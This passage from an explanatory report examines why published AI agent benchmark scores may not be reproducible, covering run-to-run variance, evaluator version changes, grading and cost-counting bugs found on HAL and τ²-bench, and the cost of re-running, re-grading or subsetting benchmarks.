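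It is less clear whether the ranking would hold in a real service. Both studies with people used a single agent, so they show that simulated users can shift a score but not whether they change the order of agents. Real tools could change the order too. In WildAGTEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning both scored 78.3% without unusual format rules, but 54.3% and 69.6% with them. Judging by the percentages, this test probably had only 46 calls, so the gap is about seven calls. A replica without such rules would not have shown this gap.

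A replica can't show how often an agent would succeed with real customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with human users and reporting whether the ranking changes. An airline could combine this with a test account on its own booking system, which would expose the agent to the access rules, delays and untidy records that the replica leaves out.

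## Why a published score may not be recovered

An executable replica gives every agent the same tools and data, but two teams that test the same model on it can still publish different scores. The model may act differently from one run to the next, the evaluator may have changed between the two tests, or the software around the benchmark may have a bug that can't be detected from the score alone.

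### Rerunning, re-grading and rebuilding

To rerun a benchmark, a tester has the agent attempt every task again and scores the new rollouts. If several reruns give about the same score, the original result wasn't due to luck. The score may still be wrong, because the same software makes the same mistakes each time. An agent that does nothing would pass the same 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks on every rerun.

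To re-grade, a tester runs a different evaluator on the stored rollouts. Because the agent's actions are fixed, a matching score shows that the result doesn't depend on one version of the scoring code, but not that the agent would succeed again. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-graded saved τ-bench rollouts with evaluators that compare either the final data or the tool calls. The choice of evaluator changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

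In an independent rebuild, someone reimplements the benchmark's software and tests a model on the new version. If the new score matches the published one, that suggests the score doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code. However, a rebuild usually copies the tasks and reference answers, along with their errors. Inspect Evals has rebuilt τ²-bench and compares its results for GPT-5 with the official leaderboard.

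| Domain | Rebuild (standard error) | Official leaderboard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retail | 82.5% (3.6) | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% (7.1) | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% (2.3) | 95.8% |

All three differences are smaller than one standard error. But the airline result is compatible with a true score from about 44% to 72%, so a bug that shifted the score by ten points could go unnoticed. The rebuild also gave GPT-5 one attempt per task and no message limit, while the leaderboard uses four attempts and a limit of 100 messages. For the newer banking domain, the rebuild leaves out the official search setup, and Inspect Evals warns that the banking results aren't directly comparable.

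When two implementations of a benchmark give different scores, the scores alone don't show which one is wrong. Masters and colleagues cite an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 with one team's code and 48.8 with another's, because the two programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times without changing the setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation 5.4 points.

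Some of this variation is due to chance. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails would make it smaller. The observed standard deviation is larger, so something, such as an outage of a live service, may have shifted many results together in some runs. But 23 runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely enough to be sure.

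At this level of variation, a tester would need to run two models about 18 times each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference between them. Most published scores come from far fewer runs. All 26 entries on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in March 2026 came from single runs of 50 tasks, and the top 13 were within 12 points of one another.

Scores on other agent benchmarks also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), single-run scores there varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The larger number of tasks explains part of the difference from LiveMCPBench, since going from 95 tasks to 500 more than halves the variation due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a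 two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

Scores sometimes vary little between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop computer tasks five times each and got the same score on all five attempts for 48 of them. The agent may still have behaved differently from one attempt to the next, because an evaluator can give the same score to very different rollouts.

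### Agent variation and judge variation

By default, a language model writes new key points for every LiveMCPBench run, and the judge grades the rollouts against them. For the task of summarizing trends on a reading app, one list of key points might require only a saved PDF with a summary and a word cloud, while another might also require the summary to name several books. The same PDF could pass under the first list and fail under the second.

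In the procedure that Mo and colleagues describe, every task has a verified list of key points and DeepSeek-V3 is the default judge. The scorer in the 23 runs instead used human-written steps only if the model failed to produce a list of key points, and its default judge was the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The published procedure may therefore give more consistent scores than the default software.

Each of the 23 runs had new rollouts, new key points and new verdicts. If these sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

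total variance = agent variance + criteria variance + verdict variance.

Here the agent's part of the variance includes any changes in the live tools. The 23 scores give only the total variance, about 29 (5.4²), and more runs of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not separate out the agent's part. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this, although elsewhere they define the spread as variation due solely to the evaluation.

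A tester could separate the sources of variation by saving the rollouts from one run and re-grading them many times. If the key points stayed fixed, any variation would come from the verdicts. Letting the model write new key points for each re-grade would add the variation in criteria. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe such a test but didn't run it.

Mo and colleagues re-graded their rollouts once with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B. All 12 models scored lower, by 1 to 13 points and about 7 on average. The top four and bottom four models kept their ranks, while the middle four changed order. A LiveMCPBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used, but the broad ranking depends less on the judge. This comparison doesn't measure how much one judge's scores vary when it grades the same rollouts again.

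Evidence from coding agents suggests that the agent can cause much of the variation in scores between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times and attributed 60.5% of the variance in its overall score to whether the agent reached a correct final state, which is checked by code. LiveMCPBench has no such checks, so its judge may account for a larger share of the variance.

### A gap caused by missing grades

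Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was meant to reduce such problems by running many benchmarks with one shared harness. The harness logs every model call, tracks costs and saves complete rollouts (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) used these public records to check HAL's scores, did the same for τ²-bench, and found four errors without running any agents. Liu also co-wrote the study of BFCL's unscored turn.

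The largest effect was on a comparison of two scaffolds. A scaffold is the code that turns a model into an agent by writing its instructions, passing on its tool calls and deciding when it stops. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for that benchmark, and Generalist, which it also uses elsewhere. On the 41 tasks whose reference answer looks up or changes data, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. The gap appeared to come from using a general-purpose agent.

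τ-bench's evaluator runs only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or when the simulated customer replies with the stop marker. Generalist does its work, sends one closing message and exits. Unless it had already transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the marker. The evaluator then never ran, and HAL stored a score of zero. The evaluator graded 98% of Tool-Calling's rollouts but only 51% of Generalist's.

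Liu identified the graded rollouts from traces the evaluator leaves in the record, as explained below. To grade the rest, Liu replayed the agent's calls in τ-bench's environment and applied the benchmark's own rule. The table gives the results for the 41 tasks, with Tool-Calling's scores after the same re-grade.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
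| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

Weighting by the number of rollouts raises Generalist's average from about 28% to 42% and leaves Tool-Calling's at about 41%, so the 13-point gap nearly disappears. Generalist still scores lower with seven of the nine models, but its leads of about ten points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset this. Each row has only 40 to 82 Generalist rollouts, so the small gaps that remain could be due to chance.

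Much of the gain comes from tasks whose reference answer only looks up data, which an agent can pass by doing very little. Tool-Calling gets the same credit on these tasks, so the comparison is fair. On tasks that require a database change, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, but the evidence of real success is clearer because all 23 newly passing rollouts contain the required change.

The published zeros made it look as if Generalist had failed to handle bookings. An agent that leaves before the customer replies has arguably not finished the job, but that would be a fault in how Generalist ends conversations. Grading every rollout doesn't fix the tasks that Princeton lists as faulty.

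### Model calls counted twice

In a separate error, HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice. HAL logs model calls with Weave, a tracing library that stores each step as a record called a span. When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper library, Weave can log one span for the wrapper and another inside it for the request to the model's provider. Both spans contain the same response and token count, but HAL added up all the spans to calculate the cost.

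Liu compared HAL's reported usage with two totals, one for all spans and one for only the outermost spans. In 133 of 134 runs with logs, the reported figure matched the total for all spans. HAL's figure was exactly double the outermost total in 70 runs and equal to it in 46. Reported costs were 36.5% too high overall.

HAL reported double the actual cost for some runs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, so readers could not reliably compare agents' costs. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two were listed at about double the correct amount. An agent that cost $60 could therefore be listed at about $120 and appear more expensive than one that cost $80.

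HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98 for the 50 airline tasks, but counting only the outermost spans gives $74.99, half that. Both prices are believable, so a reader can't detect the duplicate calls from the listed cost alone. HAL's developers had removed these duplicates from the transcripts for their own log analysis, but not from the cost column.

Public software packages also count tokens differently. Masters and colleagues found that two conventions gave counts that differed by a factor of two for the same call when the provider had cached part of the prompt.

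### The evaluator's calls in the agent's record

τ-bench's evaluator finds the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference calls. The same function runs both the agent's calls and the reference calls, and it adds them all to one list. HAL saved this whole list, including the reference calls, as the agent's actions.

In the San Francisco task, for example, an agent might transfer the passenger to a human without calling any other tool. The saved record could still show a cancellation and a new booking, because the evaluator made those calls afterward. Liu found 58 such records, which contained the whole reference sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls.

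Liu detected the evaluator's extra calls by extracting the agent's own calls from the raw model outputs and matching them with the saved list. The extra calls appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. As a check, Liu replayed the saved lists for tasks with at least two relevant reference calls. The unedited lists reproduced the recorded score 70% of the time, and removing the evaluator's calls raised this to 92%.

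Cutting off the end of each list doesn't always remove the evaluator's calls. When Generalist transferred a customer, the evaluator ran first and HAL added the agent's closing message afterward, which left the evaluator's calls in the middle of the list. Liu's first audit checked only the end of each list and missed 73 such rollouts, and Liu later published a correction.

These errors don't change HAL's accuracy scores, but they affect anyone who reuses the records. A researcher counting tool calls would include some that the agent never made, and a developer training a model on the records would partly train it on the reference answers.

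### Re-grades that changed scores

Liu tested re-grading on τ²-bench by installing four versions of its software and varying the evaluator and the task data separately. The scores changed in three domains.

Release 1.0.1 fixed the banking evaluator, and according to its release notes, old and new scores aren't comparable. In the rollouts that Liu re-graded, no pass became a failure, but some models gained more than others, so 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions changed order. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

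In the airline domain, release 1.0.0 changed the scoring criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The release notes listed the changes but didn't warn that they affected comparisons. Re-grading 800 older rollouts changed 77 verdicts, some in each direction. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. Task fixes like those in τ³-bench can make a benchmark more accurate, but re-graded scores still aren't directly comparable with older ones.

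A bug in the re-grading command made the scores for four telecom files 59 to 82 points too low, with one falling from 99% to 17%. Some telecom rollouts use a solo mode, which has no simulated customer, so the agent operates the customer's phone itself. The command detects this mode by looking for one particular agent name. The four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, and every replayed call to the phone failed. The command printed warnings but still graded the rollouts, using a phone whose settings had never changed.

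Liu traced the cause with a similar file from the agent that the command does recognize. That file kept its recorded score.

### What the maintainers did

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own records. According to notes now on the leaderboard, dated October 5, nested spans inflated some costs, and the team hasn't recalculated them. Generalist's airline scores are, according to the same notes, a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The notes also include instructions for removing the evaluator's calls from the records.

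The scores, costs and saved records themselves hadn't changed by November 3. The notes also came too late for people who had already copied the figures. In March, the airline leaderboard listed the $149.98 cost with only a caution that its costs ignored savings from caching.

Liu also told τ-bench's maintainers the underlying cause of the extra calls, and reported the re-grading problems to τ²-bench's maintainers. No maintainer had replied to either report by November 3. An outside contributor had proposed a fix for the solo-mode bug, but the maintainers hadn't adopted it. The HAL findings are therefore better confirmed than the τ²-bench ones, though anyone can rerun Liu's published scripts.

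### Checks that would expose these errors

Liu proposes that leaderboards publish the share of rollouts that the evaluator graded. If readers had seen "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%", they would have known not to compare Generalist with Tool-Calling. Masters and colleagues found that none of 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

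Missing runs can affect a comparison even when they are known. On SWE-bench Verified, one GPT-4o agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, while another submitted none for four. Masters and colleagues calculated that the gap between the two agents was 15.6 points if missing solutions counted as failures and 13.3 if they were excluded.

For costs, Liu recommends adding up only the outermost spans and printing the ratio between the two totals. A ratio of exactly two would suggest double counting. Each call in a saved record should also be labeled as coming from the agent, the simulated user or the evaluator, so that researchers could remove the evaluator's calls without guessing from their position.

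Anyone who publishes a score should also name the version of the evaluator and task data that produced it. This tells readers when two scores aren't comparable, but not how much the versions differ, so every re-grade needs a before-and-after table, ideally with the verdicts that changed on each task. τ²-bench published such a comparison for its banking scores, and its release 2.0.0 puts old and new results on separate leaderboard pages. Terminal-Bench (2026) compared average scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 when it repaired its tasks. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

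No single check would catch all four errors. In the faulty telecom re-grade, the evaluator ran on every rollout, so the graded share would have been 100%. A before-and-after table would have revealed the drop, but only if someone looked at it. Liu therefore also wants the re-grading command to stop with an error when too many replayed calls return responses that differ from the originals.

### Why open code and logs are not enough

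Liu could not have done the audit if HAL had published only scores. With the saved calls and the evaluator's code, Liu could grade the missing rollouts without the expense of running the models again. Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each score. It would contain the complete record of every rollout, the rule that produced the score, and a list of whatever that rule left out.

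Rerunning open code can reproduce its errors. Anyone who reran HAL's software with Generalist would again have received zeros for ungraded rollouts, and the matching result would have made the score look more reliable. The saved records would also have passed a simple completeness check, even though they contained calls the agent never made. Finding such errors requires recalculating the results by a different method. The files were public, but these errors didn't come to light until Liu did this.

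Publishing the code also doesn't preserve the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Services that pass requests to several providers may also use differently compressed versions of the same model. A later tester can therefore run identical code on what is in effect a different model and get a different score. The stored rollouts are then the only evidence of what the original model did.

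## What reproduction costs

Liu's audit of HAL and τ²-bench took a few days and required no model calls, because it used existing rollouts. HAL's rollouts had cost about $40,000 to produce.

The cost of checking a score depends on how much of the work the tester repeats. *CXBench* (2026), a customer service benchmark, distinguishes three procedures. Rerunning a task requires new calls to the agent and the simulated customer. Re-grading a stored rollout requires only new judge calls, or none if code does the scoring. Recalculating the averages from saved verdicts requires no model calls.

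### Where the money and time go

Model providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output than for input. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input, because each step resends the earlier conversation to the model. *MCPHunt* (2026), which studies how agents carry data between MCP servers, used about 63,200 tokens per rollout over 12 turns, and 96% of those tokens were input.

The other costs depend on where the tool responses come from.

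| Cost | Live tools | LLM-simulated tools | Executable replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | Always | Always | Always |
| Simulator tokens | Only for a simulated user | For each new tool response and any simulated user | Only for a simulated user |
| Judge tokens | Usually | Usually | Often none, since code can check the data |
| Paid services and quotas | Often | None | None |
| Accounts and credentials | One per protected service, plus the model provider | Model provider only | Model provider only |
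| Computing | Containers for the servers | Little, unless the simulator runs locally | Machines for the apps and databases |
| Engineering | Replacing tools that change | Describing tools and keeping the simulator fixed | Writing and testing the code |
| Expert review | Tasks and verdicts | Tasks, verdicts and simulated responses | Tasks, verdicts and the replica's rules |

Using recorded responses avoids most of the charges for live services and simulators. A replica takes the most work to build but is cheap to run.

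AppWorld is a simulated environment in which agents operate everyday apps. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) ran two systems on 57 AppWorld tasks for $43.97 in model fees, about $0.39 per attempt. The total excludes rent for the machine, which each system used for between 0.8 and 2.5 hours.

### Measured running costs

HAL's 21,730 rollouts, which Kapoor and colleagues reported in October 2025, cost about $1.84 each on average. Evaluating one agent cost about $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, but more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate websites. Model prices differed even more. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

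*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. Its price list has only seven HAL benchmarks, and their medians add up to $790, so the total probably covers seven.

Tool-use benchmarks are relatively cheap to run. On *TAU-bench Airline*, as of March 2026, a run of all 50 tasks cost between $0.31 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, with a median of about $22. Costs for the 115 retail tasks varied even more in a July 2025 copy of *TAU-bench Retail*, from $6.80 with GPT-4o mini to $1,135.22 with GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $45.89 and scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5.

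These leaderboard prices come from the cost column that counts some model calls twice. Liu found doubled costs in 44 of the 94 rows that could be compared with logs. Ndzomga's medians use the same column, and the $40,000 total probably does too, since Ndzomga's total for a slightly larger set of runs is $46,000. If the 36.5% overstatement Liu measured in 133 runs applied to all of HAL, the real total would be about $29,000, or $1.35 per rollout.

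The column also excludes discounts for cached input, which can greatly reduce the cost of running agents that repeatedly reread the same conversation. In 24 rollouts described in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), 79% of the input tokens came from a cache.

### Judges and human reviewers

Re-grading can cost more than running the agent again. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* tested four grading systems on 24 rollouts that cost $14.36 to produce. All four systems used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model. Grading every rollout once cost $9.81 with the cheapest system and $80.92 with the most expensive, which is 0.7 to 5.6 times the cost of the rollouts.

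Having people review runs costs more than producing them. Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 annotator-hours auditing 496 runs. At an assumed $50 an hour, the audit cost about $4,450, or $9 per run, almost five times HAL's average cost of producing a rollout. At the same pace and hourly rate, reading all of HAL's rollouts would take about 3,900 hours and cost $195,000.

### A benchmark with live tools

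Bandi and colleagues report that each MCP-Atlas task took an average of 4.6 hours of expert labor to write, check and document. For 1,000 tasks, that is 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Testers who rerun this live benchmark don't repeat that work, but its maintainers repeat part of it whenever a tool changes and they have to replace a task. Replacing 5% of the tasks at the same rate would take 230 hours.

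Running one model on all 1,000 tasks took 2 to 18 hours on one workstation, with 8 to 12 tasks running at once. The judge checks each factual claim in a separate call, so grading one model took about 4,700 calls and another two hours. The full comparison of 20 models needed about 94,000 judge calls, and repeating it with three judges needed 282,000. LiveMCPBench makes only two scoring calls per task, but each call includes much more text, so the number of calls does not reliably indicate the price.

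Access to the servers is a bigger obstacle than computing. According to the code repository from Bandi and colleagues, 20 of the 36 servers need no setup, 11 need an access key, and five need both a key and data that the tester must load into an account. A tester who used only the 20 servers that need no setup would lose most of the benchmark, because nearly every task needs at least two servers. If tasks drew on all 36 servers evenly and independently, only about 23% could still be run.

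Outsiders also can't reproduce the headline score on the benchmark by Bandi and colleagues, because half of the tasks are private. Most models score higher on the public half, by as much as 9.6 points. The full score is the average of the two halves, so an exact rerun of the public tasks could score almost five points above it. A fairer comparison is with the original score on the public half. EvalScope, a separate testing package, has its own version of the benchmark, but according to its documentation, the results may not match the official leaderboard.

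Outages raise the cost of reproduction because some rollouts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent and have to be rerun. Harness Lab, the software that Vaghasiya and colleagues used for their audit, can rerun selected failures and merge the new results into the old score. Rerunning a failure is fair only when an outage caused it. If a tester reran every failure once for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, its expected score would rise to 91%.

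### The price of a precise comparison

A single cheap run often can't answer the question a tester cares about, which is whether one model is better than another. Suppose two models' scores both vary as much as in the repeated LiveMCPBench runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and a tester runs each model n times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their average scores is then roughly

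± 1.96 × 5.4 × √(2/n).

With one run of each model, the interval is ±15 points. Five runs of each narrow it to ±6.7, and 25 narrow it to ±3. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs, so ±1.5 points would need about 100 runs of each model.

Running both models 25 times on each of 95 tasks takes 4,750 rollouts. The table shows their cost, estimated in two ways. The first three rows use the average token count per rollout in *MCPHunt* and the prices Kapoor and colleagues list for September 2025, assuming no caching discount and the same price for both models. The last row uses HAL's average cost.

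| Assumption | Cost per rollout | Cost of 4,750 rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash prices | $0.007 | $34 |
| GPT-5 prices | $0.10 | $486 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 prices | $1.11 | $5,260 |
| HAL average | $1.84 | $8,740 |

These totals leave out 9,500 scoring calls and any fees for live services. At *MCPHunt*'s average of one minute per rollout, the work would take about 79 hours one task at a time, or about eight hours with ten tasks in parallel. Experts would need about 850 hours to check every verdict, so a tester could realistically have only a sample checked.

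A more consistent evaluator would lower the cost, because the number of runs needed is proportional to the variance. If half the variance came from the newly written key points and the judge's verdicts, removing that half would reduce the runs needed from 25 to about 13. The interval covers only variation between runs on these 95 tasks, so more runs can't show whether the result would hold on other tasks.

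### Running fewer tasks

Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on the benchmark tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, costs money to run but doesn't help rank them. In the statistical model behind the method, the information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This value is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and less than 0.05 at 5%.

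To test the method, Ndzomga repeatedly set some agents aside, used the other agents' results to choose tasks, and compared the ranking on those tasks with the ranking on the full benchmark. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Median saving per run | Average rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ-bench airline | 28 of 50 | $10 | 0.94 |
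| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | $44 | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | $95 | 0.92 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | $70 | 0.95 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | $39 | 0.94 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | $189 | 0.92 |

The savings are calculated as if cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks, and the errors in HAL's prices carry over into them. Random subsets of the same size were less dependable. On the airline tasks, their average correlation was 0.86, and the lowest was 0.71.

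The method first needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and closer to 15 for stable choices. It also needs enough tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode has only four such tasks, and the correlation there fell to 0.74.

The correlations probably make the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice. The score on the smaller set uses the same rollouts as the full score, so any lucky passes count in both, which wouldn't happen if the smaller set were run separately.

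A preserved ranking can still be wrong. The airline results came from HAL, which had stored many ungraded rollouts as failures. If a wrong reference answer made every agent fail a task, the filter would drop that task, but it would keep the τ-bench task with two credit cards, which about half of agents would pass by luck.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Across the eight benchmarks, Ndzomga found that smaller task sets were much better at predicting agents' rankings than their scores. When the test held out all agents built on one scaffold, the best task-selection method for each benchmark still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But its predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores on the full benchmark, compared with 90% when the test held out one agent at a time.

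Suppose every earlier agent passes the same 40 of 100 tasks and fails the same 20, so only the remaining 40 separate them. Agent A passes 28 of those 40 and agent B passes 20. Their full scores are 68% and 60%, while their scores on the 40 tasks alone are 70% and 50%. The order is the same, but the gap is 20 points instead of 8. The full score is still easy to calculate from the 40-task score, as long as new agents also pass the 40 easy tasks and fail the 20 hard ones.

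Now suppose agent C passes 20 of the middle tasks and 15 of the hard ones. It scores 75% on the full set, the highest of the three, but ties with B on the smaller set. The subset preserves the ranking only if differences on the omitted tasks don't outweigh differences on the tasks it keeps. Predicting an absolute score also requires the agent's results on the omitted tasks to follow the pattern of earlier agents. A large jump in ability can break both conditions, so Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs and a new selection of tasks when the rankings begin to diverge.

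### When a partial run is enough

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asks a stricter question: if one system beats another on the full benchmark, how many tasks must a tester run to reach the same conclusion? Huang replayed results in many different orders and allowed the tester to leave a comparison undecided. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it gave the wrong answer in at most 5% of cases in either direction, rarely reached a conclusion before covering every group of tasks, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided.

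By this standard, AppWorld needed 15% of its tasks, the τ-bench family 25%, and SWE-bench Verified 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task set of coding problems, did not meet the standard even with 95% of its tasks. The τ-bench figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four systems.

The share of tasks a tester needs to run depends heavily on the rules. If the tester only wants to know whether a system leads by more than 10 points, 35% of SWE-bench Lite is enough. If the coverage rule is loosened by one task per code repository, 75% is enough even for the original question. The coverage rule probably also explains much of the difficulty with SWE-bench Verified. After a quarter of its tasks had been run, 94% of comparisons were undecided, although one system led by more than 10 points in 54 of the 78 pairs.

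This helps explain why Ndzomga's results look more encouraging. A rank correlation counts every correctly ordered pair, including many that are far apart, and doesn't require each comparison to be convincing on its own. A developer can get a rough ranking of 30 agents from a small set of tasks, but may need nearly all the tasks to choose between two close competitors.

Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to reduce cost. On the τ-bench family, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never covered the airline, retail and telecom domains in the required proportions. In four of the five comparisons where one system actually led by more than five points, this order produced the false conclusion that it did not.

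### Who can afford to check a score

HAL had outside funding and free model credits from OpenAI, but Kapoor and colleagues still didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated the cost at about $20,000. They also paid to run one τ-bench agent, then threw out the results after finding test examples in its instructions, a loss that a small laboratory could seldom afford.

Engineering work can be as much of a barrier to reproduction as fees. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. HAL's shared software cut this to hours, but it needed repairs whenever something it depended on changed. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several agents stopped working. HAL's code repository has been archived since July 2026, so anyone who tests new models with it may have to make such repairs themselves.

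Still, some independent checks are affordable. A median run of the airline tasks costs about as much as a restaurant meal, and runs with cheap models cost far less. Checks are expensive when they measure small differences, use the most expensive models, or need experts to read thousands of rollouts.

Stored rollouts make some of these checks affordable, since one team pays to run the agents and everyone else can reuse the results. Liu found HAL's errors this way, and Huang, an independent researcher, used only public records. Ndzomga, who also worked on HAL, asks every leaderboard to publish a single file with each agent's result on each task. The file would cost almost nothing to produce because the evaluation has already generated the data.

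But Liu could re-grade the airline results without model calls only because code computes the scores. Liu also points out that relying on volunteers to recalculate results will catch only a small fraction of the errors.

Some makers of live benchmarks can't publish everything their agents saw. Bandi and colleagues release the models' responses and scores, but not the complete tool outputs, because those are subject to each service's terms. An outsider can re-grade the final answers against the list of claims, but can't fully check them against what the tools returned at the time.
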